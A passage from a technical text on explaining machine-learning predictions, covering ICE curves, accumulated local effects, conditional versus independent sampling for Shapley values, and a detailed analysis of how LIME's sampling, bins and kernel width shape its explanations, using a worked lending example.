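The simplest remedy is to keep the ICE curve and show where the data are. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the person's actual value. If similar people's curves have no dots over some range, the model is probably extrapolating there. An analyst could also draw the part of the curve supported by data as a solid line and the rest as a dashed one. In the changed lending example, the applicant's curve for amount would be solid from 0 to 1 and dashed below 0.

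Deciding where the solid part ends is easy with three features and hard with 40, because few people will be similar to the applicant in all 40. Molnar and colleagues show that checking correlations is not enough, because two features can depend strongly on each other and still have a correlation near 0. They recommend adding a measure that detects other kinds of dependence. They also advise against evenly spaced grids, which can include values that nobody has when a feature has a few extreme values.

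### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative to the PDP is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. Instead of moving everyone across the whole range of a feature, it moves each person a short distance from their actual value. For the loan amount, the definition is:

ALE(a) = ∫ E[∂f/∂amount | amount = z] dz − constant, with z running from −1 to a

The expression inside the integral is the average slope of the model's output among people whose amount is z. The integral adds up these slopes from the smallest loan to a loan of size a, and the constant makes the average height of the curve 0.

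In practice, the analyst divides the range into intervals. For each person in an interval, the analyst queries the model with the amount at the lower end and again at the upper end, leaving that person's other features unchanged. The average difference is the effect for that interval. In the changed lending example, the lender's formula gives these results with four intervals:

| Amount | Security of the people in the interval | Average difference | Running total |
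|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | Below 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | Below 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 or more | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 or more | 2.5 | 0 |

After centring, the curve falls from 2.5 at the smallest loan to −2.5 at an amount of 0, then rises to 2.5 at the largest. This is how predictions vary with amount among real applicants, whereas the PDP was flat. In Apley's tests with correlated features, the ALE plots were close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 neural networks. They also need only two queries per person, however many intervals there are, while a PDP with 50 grid points needs 50 per person.

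ALE's main drawback for explaining one decision is that it gives an average and has no curve for an individual. It can also hide differences between models. The simpler model without collateral has exactly the same ALE plot for amount as the lender's formula, so the applicant cannot learn from the plot whether collateral matters.

The choice of intervals can also change the result. In the lender's formula, an interval for security from −0.5 to 0 shows a drop of 5, because everyone in it has a small loan and moves up to the threshold. An interval from −0.25 to 0.25 shows no change, because the effects on small and large loans cancel out.

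Interactions between features also cause problems. If a model multiplies two positively correlated features that are each centred on 0, the ALE plot for either feature is U-shaped, while the PDP is flat. Apley considers it largely academic which plot is better, because neither should be read on its own when the interaction is strong.

### Conditional sampling

Another remedy is to choose values for the other features that realistically occur with the value under study. Analysts call this conditional sampling, as opposed to independent sampling, which ignores the relationship between the features. The simplest version, the marginal plot or M plot, averages the model's outputs for people who have a given value. It avoids inputs that do not occur, but it mixes the effects of related features. In Apley's example, the M plot for the first feature also includes the effect of the second, because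 the two rise together.

Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) prove this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a model that returns the first of its two features. The two features always have the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the model's output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average.

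Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, split this 1/2 between the features by revealing them one at a time and averaging each feature's effect over the possible orders. With conditional sampling, revealing the second feature first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because the first feature must then be 1 as well. Revealing it last adds nothing. Its contribution is therefore 1/4, the same as that of the feature the model uses. With independent sampling, the second feature gets 0 and the first gets 1/2.

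The opposite error is possible as well. Here are the Shapley values for the applicant in the changed lending example, measured from the average prediction of 2.5:

| Model | Sampling | Tenure | Amount | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's formula | Independent | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lender's formula | Conditional | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Model without collateral | Independent | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0 |
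| Model without collateral | Conditional | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0 |

Conditional sampling assigns no credit to security, even for the formula that uses it. Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs, which are identical for the two models.

Conditional sampling also requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. Molnar and colleagues warn that this dependence is difficult to estimate with many continuous features, and that the explanation can only be as good as the estimate.

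### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent sampling on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world, so an analyst who wants to find out what one input does should change it and leave the others as they were. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, objecting that independent sampling tests the model where there are never any data and can produce implausibly large contributions for correlated features. The contribution of 448 for property tax fits that description.

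Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in order of rank. Following the ranking from independent sampling reduced the predicted risk much faster. This is expected because the model's score was a weighted sum, so the Shapley value from independent sampling equals the amount by which the score changes when a feature moves to its average. The test shows which ranking better predicts the effect of editing the inputs, but not whether a borrower could make those edits.

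The other example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. Conditional sampling found more of the 40. The model relied on a few genes from groups of correlated genes, and conditional sampling also gave credit to the others in those groups. A biologist looking for genes to test would want this, because they have little interest in the particular model.

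Chen and colleagues also see a use for assigning importance to features that are not in the model. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, and conditional sampling still gave the index some importance because it was correlated with features such as waist size. The same method could reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. But a reader who took the result as a list of the model's inputs would make the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

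For someone asking about their own loan, independent sampling seems the better choice, because they want to know what this model did with this application. Combinations missing from past data can also turn up later. If property prices fell and the applicant's security dropped below 0 while the amount stayed at 0.8, the lender's formula would refuse the loan and the simpler model would approve it. The applicant would want to know which one the lender uses, and only queries outside the data can show that.

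The argument does not apply to impossible records. No applicant can have a negative capital loss, so the model's output for such a record cannot affect anybody's loan, and an analyst can safely leave it out.

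## How does LIME explain one prediction?

Unlike an ICE curve, LIME randomly changes several features at once. It then fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs and gives the surrogate's weights as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME for text and images, and their software also supports tabular data.

### Breaking a case into parts

LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise. It splits a text into its distinct words and an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME records each part as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original case is a row of 1s. Ribeiro and colleagues call this row the interpretable representation.

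These parts need not be the features that the model uses. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and an image classifier typically takes three colour values for every pixel. LIME doesn't need to work with these numbers directly, because it removes words or patches from the original and gives the model the altered copy in its usual form.

The textbook chapter *LIME* applies the method to a model that detects spam in YouTube comments. One comment, which invites people to visit the writer's channel for a Christmas song, has seven parts (six words and a smiley). The model gives it a 0.99 probability of being spam. In the chapter's sample of copies with parts removed, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is present and falls to 0.17 when it is missing, regardless of which other parts are removed. LIME therefore gives "channel!"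 a large positive weight and "visit" a weight of zero.

### Sampling, querying and weighting

An input with seven parts has only 128 combinations of parts to keep or remove, so a program could try them all. A text with 35 distinct words has about 34 billion, so LIME tries a random sample. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the software does this. By default, it makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks that many words at random and removes every occurrence of them.

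For images the default is 1,000 copies, and each superpixel has a 50% chance of staying. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the missing patches. By default, the current software fills each one with its own average colour, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

LIME then runs the model once on every copy and records a number for each. For a classifier, that number is the probability of one class, so each class gets its own explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a neural network's top three classes for an image were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and LIME highlighted different patches for each. The explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made it easier to see why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

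The time LIME takes depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, but not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the image network took about ten minutes.

Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each copy gets a weight:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

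D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A copy identical to the original has a weight of 1. For text, D is the cosine distance between the two rows of 1s and 0s, which equals 1 − √(share of words kept). By default, σ² is 0.125, so a copy that has lost half its words counts about half as much as the original, and one that has lost every word has a weight of 0.0003. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so removing "the" lowers the weight as much as removing "not".

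### Fitting the surrogate

LIME now has a table of copies, each with its row of 1s and 0s, the model's output and a weight. It looks for a simple model g that solves this problem:

minimise Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black-box model's output for a copy z, and g(z′) is the surrogate's output for the same copy written as 1s and 0s. The sum runs over all the copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the surrogate's complexity. The surrogate could be a decision tree or a list of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear model with an intercept and one weight for each part.

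The squared errors measure how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's. Errors near the case carry more weight, so LIME favors a surrogate that is more accurate there, even if it has larger errors on distant copies. The penalty Ω favors shorter explanations, even if they make the surrogate less accurate near the case. Without it, the best-fitting surrogate for a long review would probably include every word, making the explanation too long for most people to read.

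In practice the penalty is crude. It is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more. With K set to 10, LIME therefore does not check whether an eleventh word would improve the fit enough to justify a longer explanation. The user chooses K beforehand, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave varying it from case to case to future work.

Finding the best K parts is hard, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut based on the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. A strong enough penalty makes all the weights zero. LIME lowers the penalty until K parts have non-zero weights, keeps those parts, and refits their weights by weighted least squares without the penalty.

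The LIME package's documentation gives a different default. To select up to six features, the software adds them one at a time. To select more, it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. In both cases, it then fits the final surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the squares of the weights.

### The default version for tables

A lender cannot remove someone's income in the way that LIME removes a word, so the version for tables needs another meaning for 1 and 0. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numerical features:

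1. Divide each feature into four bins at its quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data.
2. For each copy and each feature, pick one of the four bins at random. Then draw a value within it from a bell curve that is cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Record a 1 if the value is in the same bin as the applicant's and a 0 if it is in any other bin.
4. Query the model for 5,000 such copies and weight them by the number of features that are in a different bin.
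5. Fit the linear surrogate by ridge regression.

Garreau and von Luxburg compare results with and without the ridge penalty and show that it makes practically no difference with 5,000 copies. The weighting uses a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and σ² is twice the square of that width. With three features, each feature in a different bin multiplies a copy's weight by about 0.74. Even a copy that differs in all three keeps a weight of 0.41, so the neighbourhood is wide.

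The lender's formula makes it possible to calculate the result by hand. All three features run evenly from −1 to 1, so the quartiles are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. For the applicant with tenure 0.8, amount 0.8 and security 0.3, the surrogate would have these weights if the number of copies were unlimited:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tenure between 0.5 and 1 | 0.200 |
| Amount between 0.5 and 1 | 0.397 |
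| Security between 0 and 0.5 | 0.397 |
| Intercept | −0.272 |

The line for security means that the surrogate adds 0.397 to its prediction for a copy with security between 0 and 0.5, compared with a copy outside that range. It does not mean that an extra unit of security adds 0.397, or that the applicant would lose 0.397 if security fell below 0, since the real loss would be 8.

The explanation includes all three features, whereas the PDPs for amount and security were flat. But it makes tenure look half as important as the amount, although tenure could not have changed the decision. The four numbers add up to the surrogate's prediction, 0.722, while the model's prediction is 4.16. The surrogate accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the model's outputs across the copies (its R²). The software returns both the surrogate's prediction and the R², so an analyst who looks at them would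 know not to rely on the weights.

The weights for amount and security are small because most of the effects cancel out across the copies, as they did in the PDPs. Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for what happens when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. With four bins, it is:

weight = 4/3 × (average output with the feature in the applicant's bin − average output over all copies)

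This is close to reading a PDP at the applicant's value. The result is exactly 0 for amount and security. The default kernel raises both weights to 0.397 by giving more influence to copies that share the applicant's bins, and a narrower kernel would raise them further.

### What the weights mean when the model is simple

LIME works better when the features do not interact. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each weight depends only on the effect of its own feature. They also prove that a feature the model never uses gets a weight of 0, apart from random noise, even if the model is complicated.

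For a linear model, the weight is the slope multiplied by the difference between the average value in the applicant's bin and the average in the other bins. Tenure has a slope of 0.2, an average of 0.75 in the applicant's bin and an average of −0.25 elsewhere, so its weight is 0.2 × (0.75 − (−0.25)) = 0.2. With the same slope, the weight for an applicant in the lowest bin would be −0.2. A negative weight can therefore mean that the applicant has a low value of a feature that helps.

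The weight can also be 0, however steep the slope. This would happen if the analyst used five bins instead of four, because an applicant with a tenure of 0 would then be in the middle bin, where the average equals the average of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features, in which changing from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero. They rightly regard this as a flaw, since the model had not changed.

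LIME uses only the bins, so everyone in the same combination of bins gets the same explanation, apart from noise. The applicant shares an explanation with everybody whose tenure and amount are both between 0.5 and 1 and whose security is between 0 and 0.5. The model's predictions for these people range from 2.6 to 5.2, so a single surrogate value cannot match them all.

### Two reasons, either of which is enough

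A different lending rule shows why it can be worth changing several features at once. Suppose a model approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. Lowering either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still enough for approval. The applicant's ICE curves for income and savings are therefore both flat and don't explain the approval.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call this problem saturation in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their example is a small neural network with two inputs. When both are on, switching off just one leaves the output unchanged. The output's gradient, which measures its response to tiny changes in the inputs, is also zero, so methods based on the gradient at that point also fail to credit either input.

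LIME's sample includes copies in which both features are low, and the model refuses those. If the four combinations count equally, the best linear fit is:

g = 0.25 + 0.5 × (income high) + 0.5 × (savings high)

| Income | Savings | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 | 0.25 |
| High | Low | 1 | 0.75 |
| Low | High | 1 | 0.75 |
| High | High | 1 | 1.25 |

The model's average output is 1 when income is high and 0.5 when it is low, so income's weight is the difference, 0.5. The same calculation gives savings a weight of 0.5. The intercept has to be 0.25 for the surrogate's average output to match the model's, which is 0.75.

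LIME identified both reasons and weighted them equally, which the ICE curves could not do. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same advantage when they explained decision trees that classified product reviews. LIME identified far more of the words the trees used than a procedure that removed one word at a time, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

In the last row of the table, the surrogate scores the applicant at 1.25, but the model's output is 1 and can never be higher. A linear formula has to add the same amount for high savings whether or not income is high, while in the model high savings add nothing if income is already high. The best linear fit spreads the error evenly and is wrong by 0.25 in every row.

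Some methods prevent this kind of mismatch by requiring the contributions to add up to the prediction minus a reference value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this requirement completeness, and Shapley values meet it. With the average output of 0.75 as the reference, they would give income and savings 0.125 each, which added to the reference makes exactly 1. LIME fits all the copies together and has no such requirement for the original case.

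A more serious problem is that different rules can produce the same weights. Suppose the model approved only people with both a high income and high savings. Over the same four combinations, LIME would again give each feature a weight of 0.5, and only the intercept would change, to −0.25. This agrees with Garreau and Mardaoui's proof that when an image model detects a shape spread over two superpixels, LIME gives each superpixel a weight of about 0.5.

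An applicant who spends their savings would keep the approval under the either-or rule but lose it under the rule that requires both. The ICE curves do show this difference, because they are flat for the either-or rule and drop from 1 to 0 for the other. An analyst who sees flat ICE curves and clearly positive LIME weights for the same features should suspect that each feature is enough on its own for the decision.

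The figure of 0.5 also depends on how often the copies have each feature. Suppose that "high" means the top quarter of applicants in the default version for tables. Each weight would then be about 0.66 under the either-or rule, with a total score of 1.43, and about 0.34 under the rule that requires both. The weights now differ between the two rules, but a reader would need to know how LIME drew and weighted the copies to interpret them.

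Mardaoui and Garreau tested a longer either-or rule on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. Their model returned 1 if the review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs, LIME gave a high weight to "food", lower positive weights to the other two words, and weights near zero to the remaining 32. The ranking is reasonable because "food" is enough by itself and the other two words are enough only together, but the weights do not show that "about" and "everything" are a pair.

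A method that gives a rule instead of weights would lose different information. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME with Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that looks for the shortest set of words that is almost always enough to keep the prediction. For a classifier that accepts a review containing "good", or both "not" and "bad", Anchors reported only "good", while LIME gave weight to all three words. In the lending example, Anchors would report that a high income (or high savings) was enough, which is true and easy for the applicant to act on but leaves out the other reason.

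### Limits of the parts and of the straight line

One of the two limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge comes from the choice of parts used to explain a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME would return a list of patches, but no such list can explain the label, because the label depends on the colour of the whole picture, not on the presence of any patch.

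Removing parts of an input also cannot show that a prediction depends on something the input lacks. *LIME* includes a second YouTube comment, which says that the singer Psy is a good guy. The model classifies it as not spam, and every word gets a weight of zero because removing words never changes the prediction. The reason may well be that the comment lacks words like "channel", but LIME cannot show this because it never adds words to the text.

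The weight LIME gives a patch also depends on how LIME removes it. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important patch can get a weight near zero if its replacement looks almost the same. For example, a clear blue sky barely changes when it is filled with its own average colour. Users can choose a fixed colour instead, which avoids this problem but may create pictures unlike any the model has seen.

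The other limit is that LIME fits a straight line. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, showing the user that figure, and trying another kind of surrogate if the fit is poor. For the either-or rule, a decision tree that checks income and then savings would reproduce the model exactly and still be short enough to read.

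The same remedy would not fully work for the lender's formula, because the bins are also a problem there. The model only distinguishes security below 0 from security of 0 or more. The default version of LIME only records whether a value falls in the applicant's bin, from 0 to 0.5, so it groups excellent security of 0.8 with weak security of −0.8. No surrogate fitted only to those 1s and 0s can separate the two, however complex it is. An analyst would have to use two bins split at 0 instead of four, and would need to suspect beforehand that 0 was the value that mattered.

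## Is a LIME explanation local, and is it faithful to the model?

The lender's formula is a hard case for LIME. LIME did much better in the first published tests, which used models simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited both kinds of model to ten words per review. They had LIME pick ten words for each review and compared these with the words the model had used. On average, LIME found over 90% of the model's words, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

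This figure is LIME's recall, the share of the words used by the model that LIME found. Listing irrelevant words doesn't lower it, so if a model used six words, LIME could list those six plus four irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Recall also doesn't depend on the size or sign of the weights. On the lender's formula, LIME would have a recall of 100% because it gives all three features a weight, even though the surrogate accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the model's outputs.

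In another, more demanding test, they marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, removed those words from each review and recorded whether the model's classification changed. They then checked whether LIME's surrogate would have predicted the change. LIME did better than the three other procedures they tried, for four kinds of model, including a random forest of 1,000 trees.

The proofs by Garreau and von Luxburg that LIME's weights are proportional to the coefficients of a linear model and ignore unused features also count in its favour. (The proportion depends on the case's bin. With values spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is 1 in the top bin but only 1/3 in the next one down, so two features with equal coefficients can get quite different weights.)

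They also prove that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. LIME's weights for a random forest are therefore the average of its weights for the individual trees, apart from random noise. Small changes to a model cannot change the explanation much. With three features and the default settings, if two models' predictions differ by at most 0.01 across the range that LIME samples, each weight differs by at most about 0.07.

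An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), was less reassuring. It studied a simplified version of LIME that weights copies by ordinary distance instead of by bins. For a model that added ten times one feature and subtracted ten times another, the explanation gave the features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equally large. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 shrank the second feature's weight to practically zero. In the default version, the weights for a linear model do not depend on the kernel width, so this cannot happen, but the weights for other models do.

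### How wide the default neighbourhood is

LIME's default kernel width for d features is 0.75√d, both in its documentation and in *lime tabular*, a copy of the source file that handles tables. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives this value, but Garreau and von Luxburg give 0.75d in their earlier analysis and √(0.75d) in their later one.

This width produces the weight of 0.41 for a copy that shares none of the applicant's bins:

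exp(−d / (2 × 0.75² × d)) = exp(−0.889) = 0.41

The number of features cancels out, so the weight is the same for a table of any size. With √(0.75d), it would be 0.51.

Distant copies have more total weight than close ones, even with a weight of 0.41 each compared with 1, because there are many more of them. With three features and four bins each, only one copy in 64 shares all of the applicant's bins, and these copies together have 3% of the total weight. Copies that share none of the bins have 33%. Shrestha and colleagues write that a width this large cannot be regarded as truly local, which seems right for the default version.

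The bins also distort what counts as close. The applicant's amount is 0.8, in the bin from 0.5 to 1. Amounts of 0.49 and −1 are both outside that bin, so LIME reduces the weight of copies with either amount equally, although 0.49 is a slightly smaller loan and −1 is the smallest possible.

LIME can give a feature a large weight even if the model does not respond to it anywhere near the case. Suppose a model with two features, tenure and amount, gives 1 when both are in their top quarter and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with a tenure of 0.8 and an amount of −0.9, the output is 0 whatever the tenure. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula nevertheless gives tenure a weight of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for someone who meets both conditions. They found the same effect with a trained decision tree and consider it undesirable.

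The weight of 0.22 has some justification, since tenure would affect the decision on this applicant if the amount were also higher. LIME can detect two sufficient reasons for a decision only because it also tries changing features together. But someone who took "local" literally would expect a weight of 0.

The neighbourhood is wide for images too. If an image is divided into 50 patches, a copy typically lacks about 25 of them, and the chance that any of the default 1,000 copies keeps 40 or more is only about 1%. The explanation therefore depends almost entirely on how the model classifies pictures with about half their content missing.

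For tables that mix numbers and categories, the analyst also has to decide how a difference in occupation compares with a difference in age. The textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* describes a distance that adds the two kinds of difference, with a factor that sets the importance of categories, and warns that distances for mixed data can be hard to determine properly. Ribeiro (2016) listed better ways to sample around a case in a table as future work in notes for prospective contributors to the LIME software.

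### How a LIME weight becomes a partial dependence

When the kernel is so wide that all copies get equal weight, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula compares the model's average output over the copies in the case's bin for a feature with its average over all copies. Both averages can be calculated from the feature's partial dependence.

Take the loan amount as the feature. LIME draws each feature independently, so fixing the amount at a value a does not affect which values of tenure and security occur with it. The model's average output over copies with that amount is therefore:

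E[f | amount = a] = E[f(tenure, a, security)] = PD(a)

This is the definition of partial dependence, except that the average is over LIME's copies and not over real applicants. Averaging PD(a) over the amounts in the applicant's bin gives the first of the formula's two averages, and averaging it over all four bins gives the second. With the formula's factor of 4/3, the weight simplifies to:

weight = average of PD in the applicant's bin − average of PD in the other three bins

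With a very wide kernel, LIME's weight for a feature equals the PDP's height in the case's bin minus its average height elsewhere. The two can still differ on real data because a PDP keeps each real person's other features together, while LIME samples them separately. This matters if those features are correlated and the model combines them.

The default kernel has a finite width, but it behaves more like an infinitely wide one as the number of features grows. Moving one feature out of the applicant's bin multiplies a copy's weight by 0.74 with three features, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with 40. With many features, then, whether a copy is in the applicant's bin for any one of them hardly affects its weight.

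Suppose the lender's table also has columns that the formula ignores, such as the applicant's branch and account number. LIME would correctly give these columns weights of 0, but they would also increase the default width. With three extra columns, the weights for amount and security would fall from 0.40 to 0.19, just below the 0.20 for tenure. With 37, they would fall to 0.03. Tenure would then rank first, as it did in the PDPs, although the model and the applicant had not changed.

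### The lending example at different widths

The weight of 0.40 for amount is much lower than we would expect from the applicant's own slope. The average amount is 0.75 in the applicant's bin and −0.25 in the others, so if amount added 5 per unit for everyone, its weight would be 5 × (0.75 − (−0.25)) = 5.0.

The difference comes from copies with weak collateral, for which amount subtracts 5 per unit. With the default width, copies with good collateral have 54% of the total weight and copies with weak collateral have 46%. The two effects nearly cancel out:

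0.54 × 5 − 0.46 × 5 = 0.40

A narrower kernel gives more weight to copies that share the applicant's bin for security, all of which have good collateral. These are the results for several widths, with an unlimited number of copies and without the small ridge penalty that the software adds:

| Kernel width | Weight of a copy that shares no bin | Weights for amount and security (each) | Weight for tenure | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
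|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Almost 0 | 4.99 | 0.20 | 3.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 3.07 | 0.20 | 3.34 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 1.30 (default, 0.75√3) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 (√(0.75 × 3)) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The model's output is 4.16. At a width of 0.25, the surrogate gives 3.90, which is close, and its weights correctly put amount and security far ahead of tenure. The remaining error arises because 3.90 is the average prediction for everyone in the same bins.

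The software cannot take full advantage of a narrow kernel. Of 5,000 copies, about 78 share all three bins, and at a width of 0.25 nearly all the weight belongs to them. Because these copies all have the same row of 1s, they contain no information about the effect of leaving a bin. The other copies have so little weight that the ridge penalty dominates and would shrink the weights for amount and security from 4.99 to about 0.36, and tenure's weight in the same proportion.

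Garreau and von Luxburg write that all the weights in a LIME explanation approach zero as the kernel narrows. This happens in the software because of the regularization penalty. Their theorem shows that without the penalty, the weights for a linear model would stay the same at every kernel width.

They also found that, in a model trained on wine data, a weight can change sign as the width changes, which they called worrying. The lender's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender raises the threshold for good collateral from 0 to 0.5, and the applicant has security of 0.6. The prediction is still 4.16, and a larger loan still raises it by 5 per unit, but now only one bin in four has good collateral. At the default width, copies in that bin have 31% of the total weight, so the weight for amount is 5 × (0.31 − 0.69) = −1.9. At a width of 0.5, their share is 71% and the weight for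 amount is 2.1.

With the default settings, the applicant would therefore be told that the large loan counted against the application, when it was one of the two reasons for approval. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths to avoid the range where weights vanish or change sign. In this example, a very large width would give −2.5, which is stable but has the wrong sign for this applicant.

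Nor would any choice of width prevent the weights of a linear model from vanishing when five bins replace four.

### A perfect local fit that leaves out the collateral

Users can turn off the bins so that LIME fits its straight line to the feature values themselves. According to LIME's documentation, the copies are still centred on the average of the data unless the user also selects an option to centre them on the case.

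Suppose an analyst does both for the original applicant, whose security is 0.3, and makes the neighbourhood so narrow that security never falls below 0. Every copy then has good collateral, so the surrogate matches the rule that is exact for such applicants, 0.2 × tenure + 5 × amount. Its score for the applicant is 4.16, its R² is 100%, and its weight for security is 0.

This explanation is perfect by the standard of local fidelity, but it leaves out security, one of the two features that decided the case. The lender would have refused the loan if the security had been below 0. Small changes in security don't affect the prediction, so a straight line fitted to them cannot show that a large change would.

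A wider neighbourhood brings security back into the explanation but makes the fit worse. If tenure and amount vary uniformly by up to 0.2 in either direction, and security by up to 0.5, a fifth of the copies now have weak collateral. The best linear fit gives security a slope of 7.7 and amount a slope of 3.0 instead of 5. Its score for the applicant falls to 2.56, and its R² is 48%. No neighbourhood wide enough to include the threshold gives a linear fit that follows the model closely.

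Shrestha and colleagues describe one response, a variant called LS-LIME that samples around the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes, instead of around the case. For this applicant, copies near a security of 0 would show that collateral matters. The explanation would then describe the nearest change of decision, which may be what a refused applicant wants to know, but it would be less accurate about how the model behaves at the applicant's own values.

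Narrow neighbourhoods also need a different way of sampling. If the kernel width is a tenth of each feature's standard deviation and the copies have the usual spread, 5,000 copies have about the same total weight as five exact copies of the applicant. With ten features instead of three, their total weight would be practically zero.

### An average that hides errors near the case

In the lending example, the default explanation's low R² and its wrong score for the applicant were clear warnings. In their earlier analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using the error at the case being explained as a hint of the explanation's reliability. They also prove that this error is generally not zero, even for a linear model.

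A high R² is less informative than a low one because R² is an average over all the copies. Burger measured how much such an average can hide. A neural network learned to tell apart two interlocking crescents made up of 2,000 artificial points. Burger then chose 50 points on the boundary, where the network's probability for one crescent was between 0.49 and 0.51.

For each of these points, Burger made 3,000 altered copies by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, fitted a logistic regression (the surrogate) to the network's classifications, and tested it on another 4,500 copies. The errors below are average squared differences between the surrogate's probability and the network's. Skill is the proportion by which the surrogate's error is lower than that of a constant prediction.

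| Distance from the point | Share of test copies | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's error near the point being explained was twice its overall error, and its predictions there were not much better than a constant. At the 50 explained points, it was wrong by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave a probability of 0.5, the surrogate would typically have given about 0.3 or 0.7. An analyst who saw only the overall skill of 0.74 would have thought the explanation fairly good.

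Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its classifications made almost no difference. The errors probably arose because the surrogate fitted one straight boundary to a region much larger than the bend in the boundary between the crescents.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for LIME, because Burger chose points on the boundary, where a network's output changes fastest, and, unlike LIME, did not give nearby copies more weight. On the other hand, the experiment used only two features. With ten features and the same noise, fewer than one copy in 500 million would be within 0.3 of the point, so a test based on the copies would contain no information about the point's immediate surroundings.

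Burger also tested LIME itself, without bins, on a random forest trained on US census records. Burger measured fidelity by comparing the surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar real people not used for training. The squared error was 0.017 when the surrogate learned from LIME's copies and 0.006 when it learned from real records of similar people. For the case being explained, the surrogate's probability was off by an average of 0.09 with LIME's copies and 0.04 with real records.

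LIME's copies were more spread out and less realistic than the records, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the larger errors. About 18% of the surrogate's outputs with LIME's copies were below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

### Variants that promise higher fidelity

Many researchers have tried to improve the fit by changing the sampling or the surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues change both in HF-LIME. To place each copy, it picks a random direction from the case and then a random distance, with short distances more likely when the kernel is narrow. This puts the copies where the kernel would have given them weight, so none are wasted. This sampling technique comes from LEMON, which Collaris and colleagues published in 2023.

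HF-LIME then replaces the straight line with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which join several straight pieces. A typical term is 0 up to some value of a feature and rises steadily above it. MARS can also multiply terms to model interactions between features.

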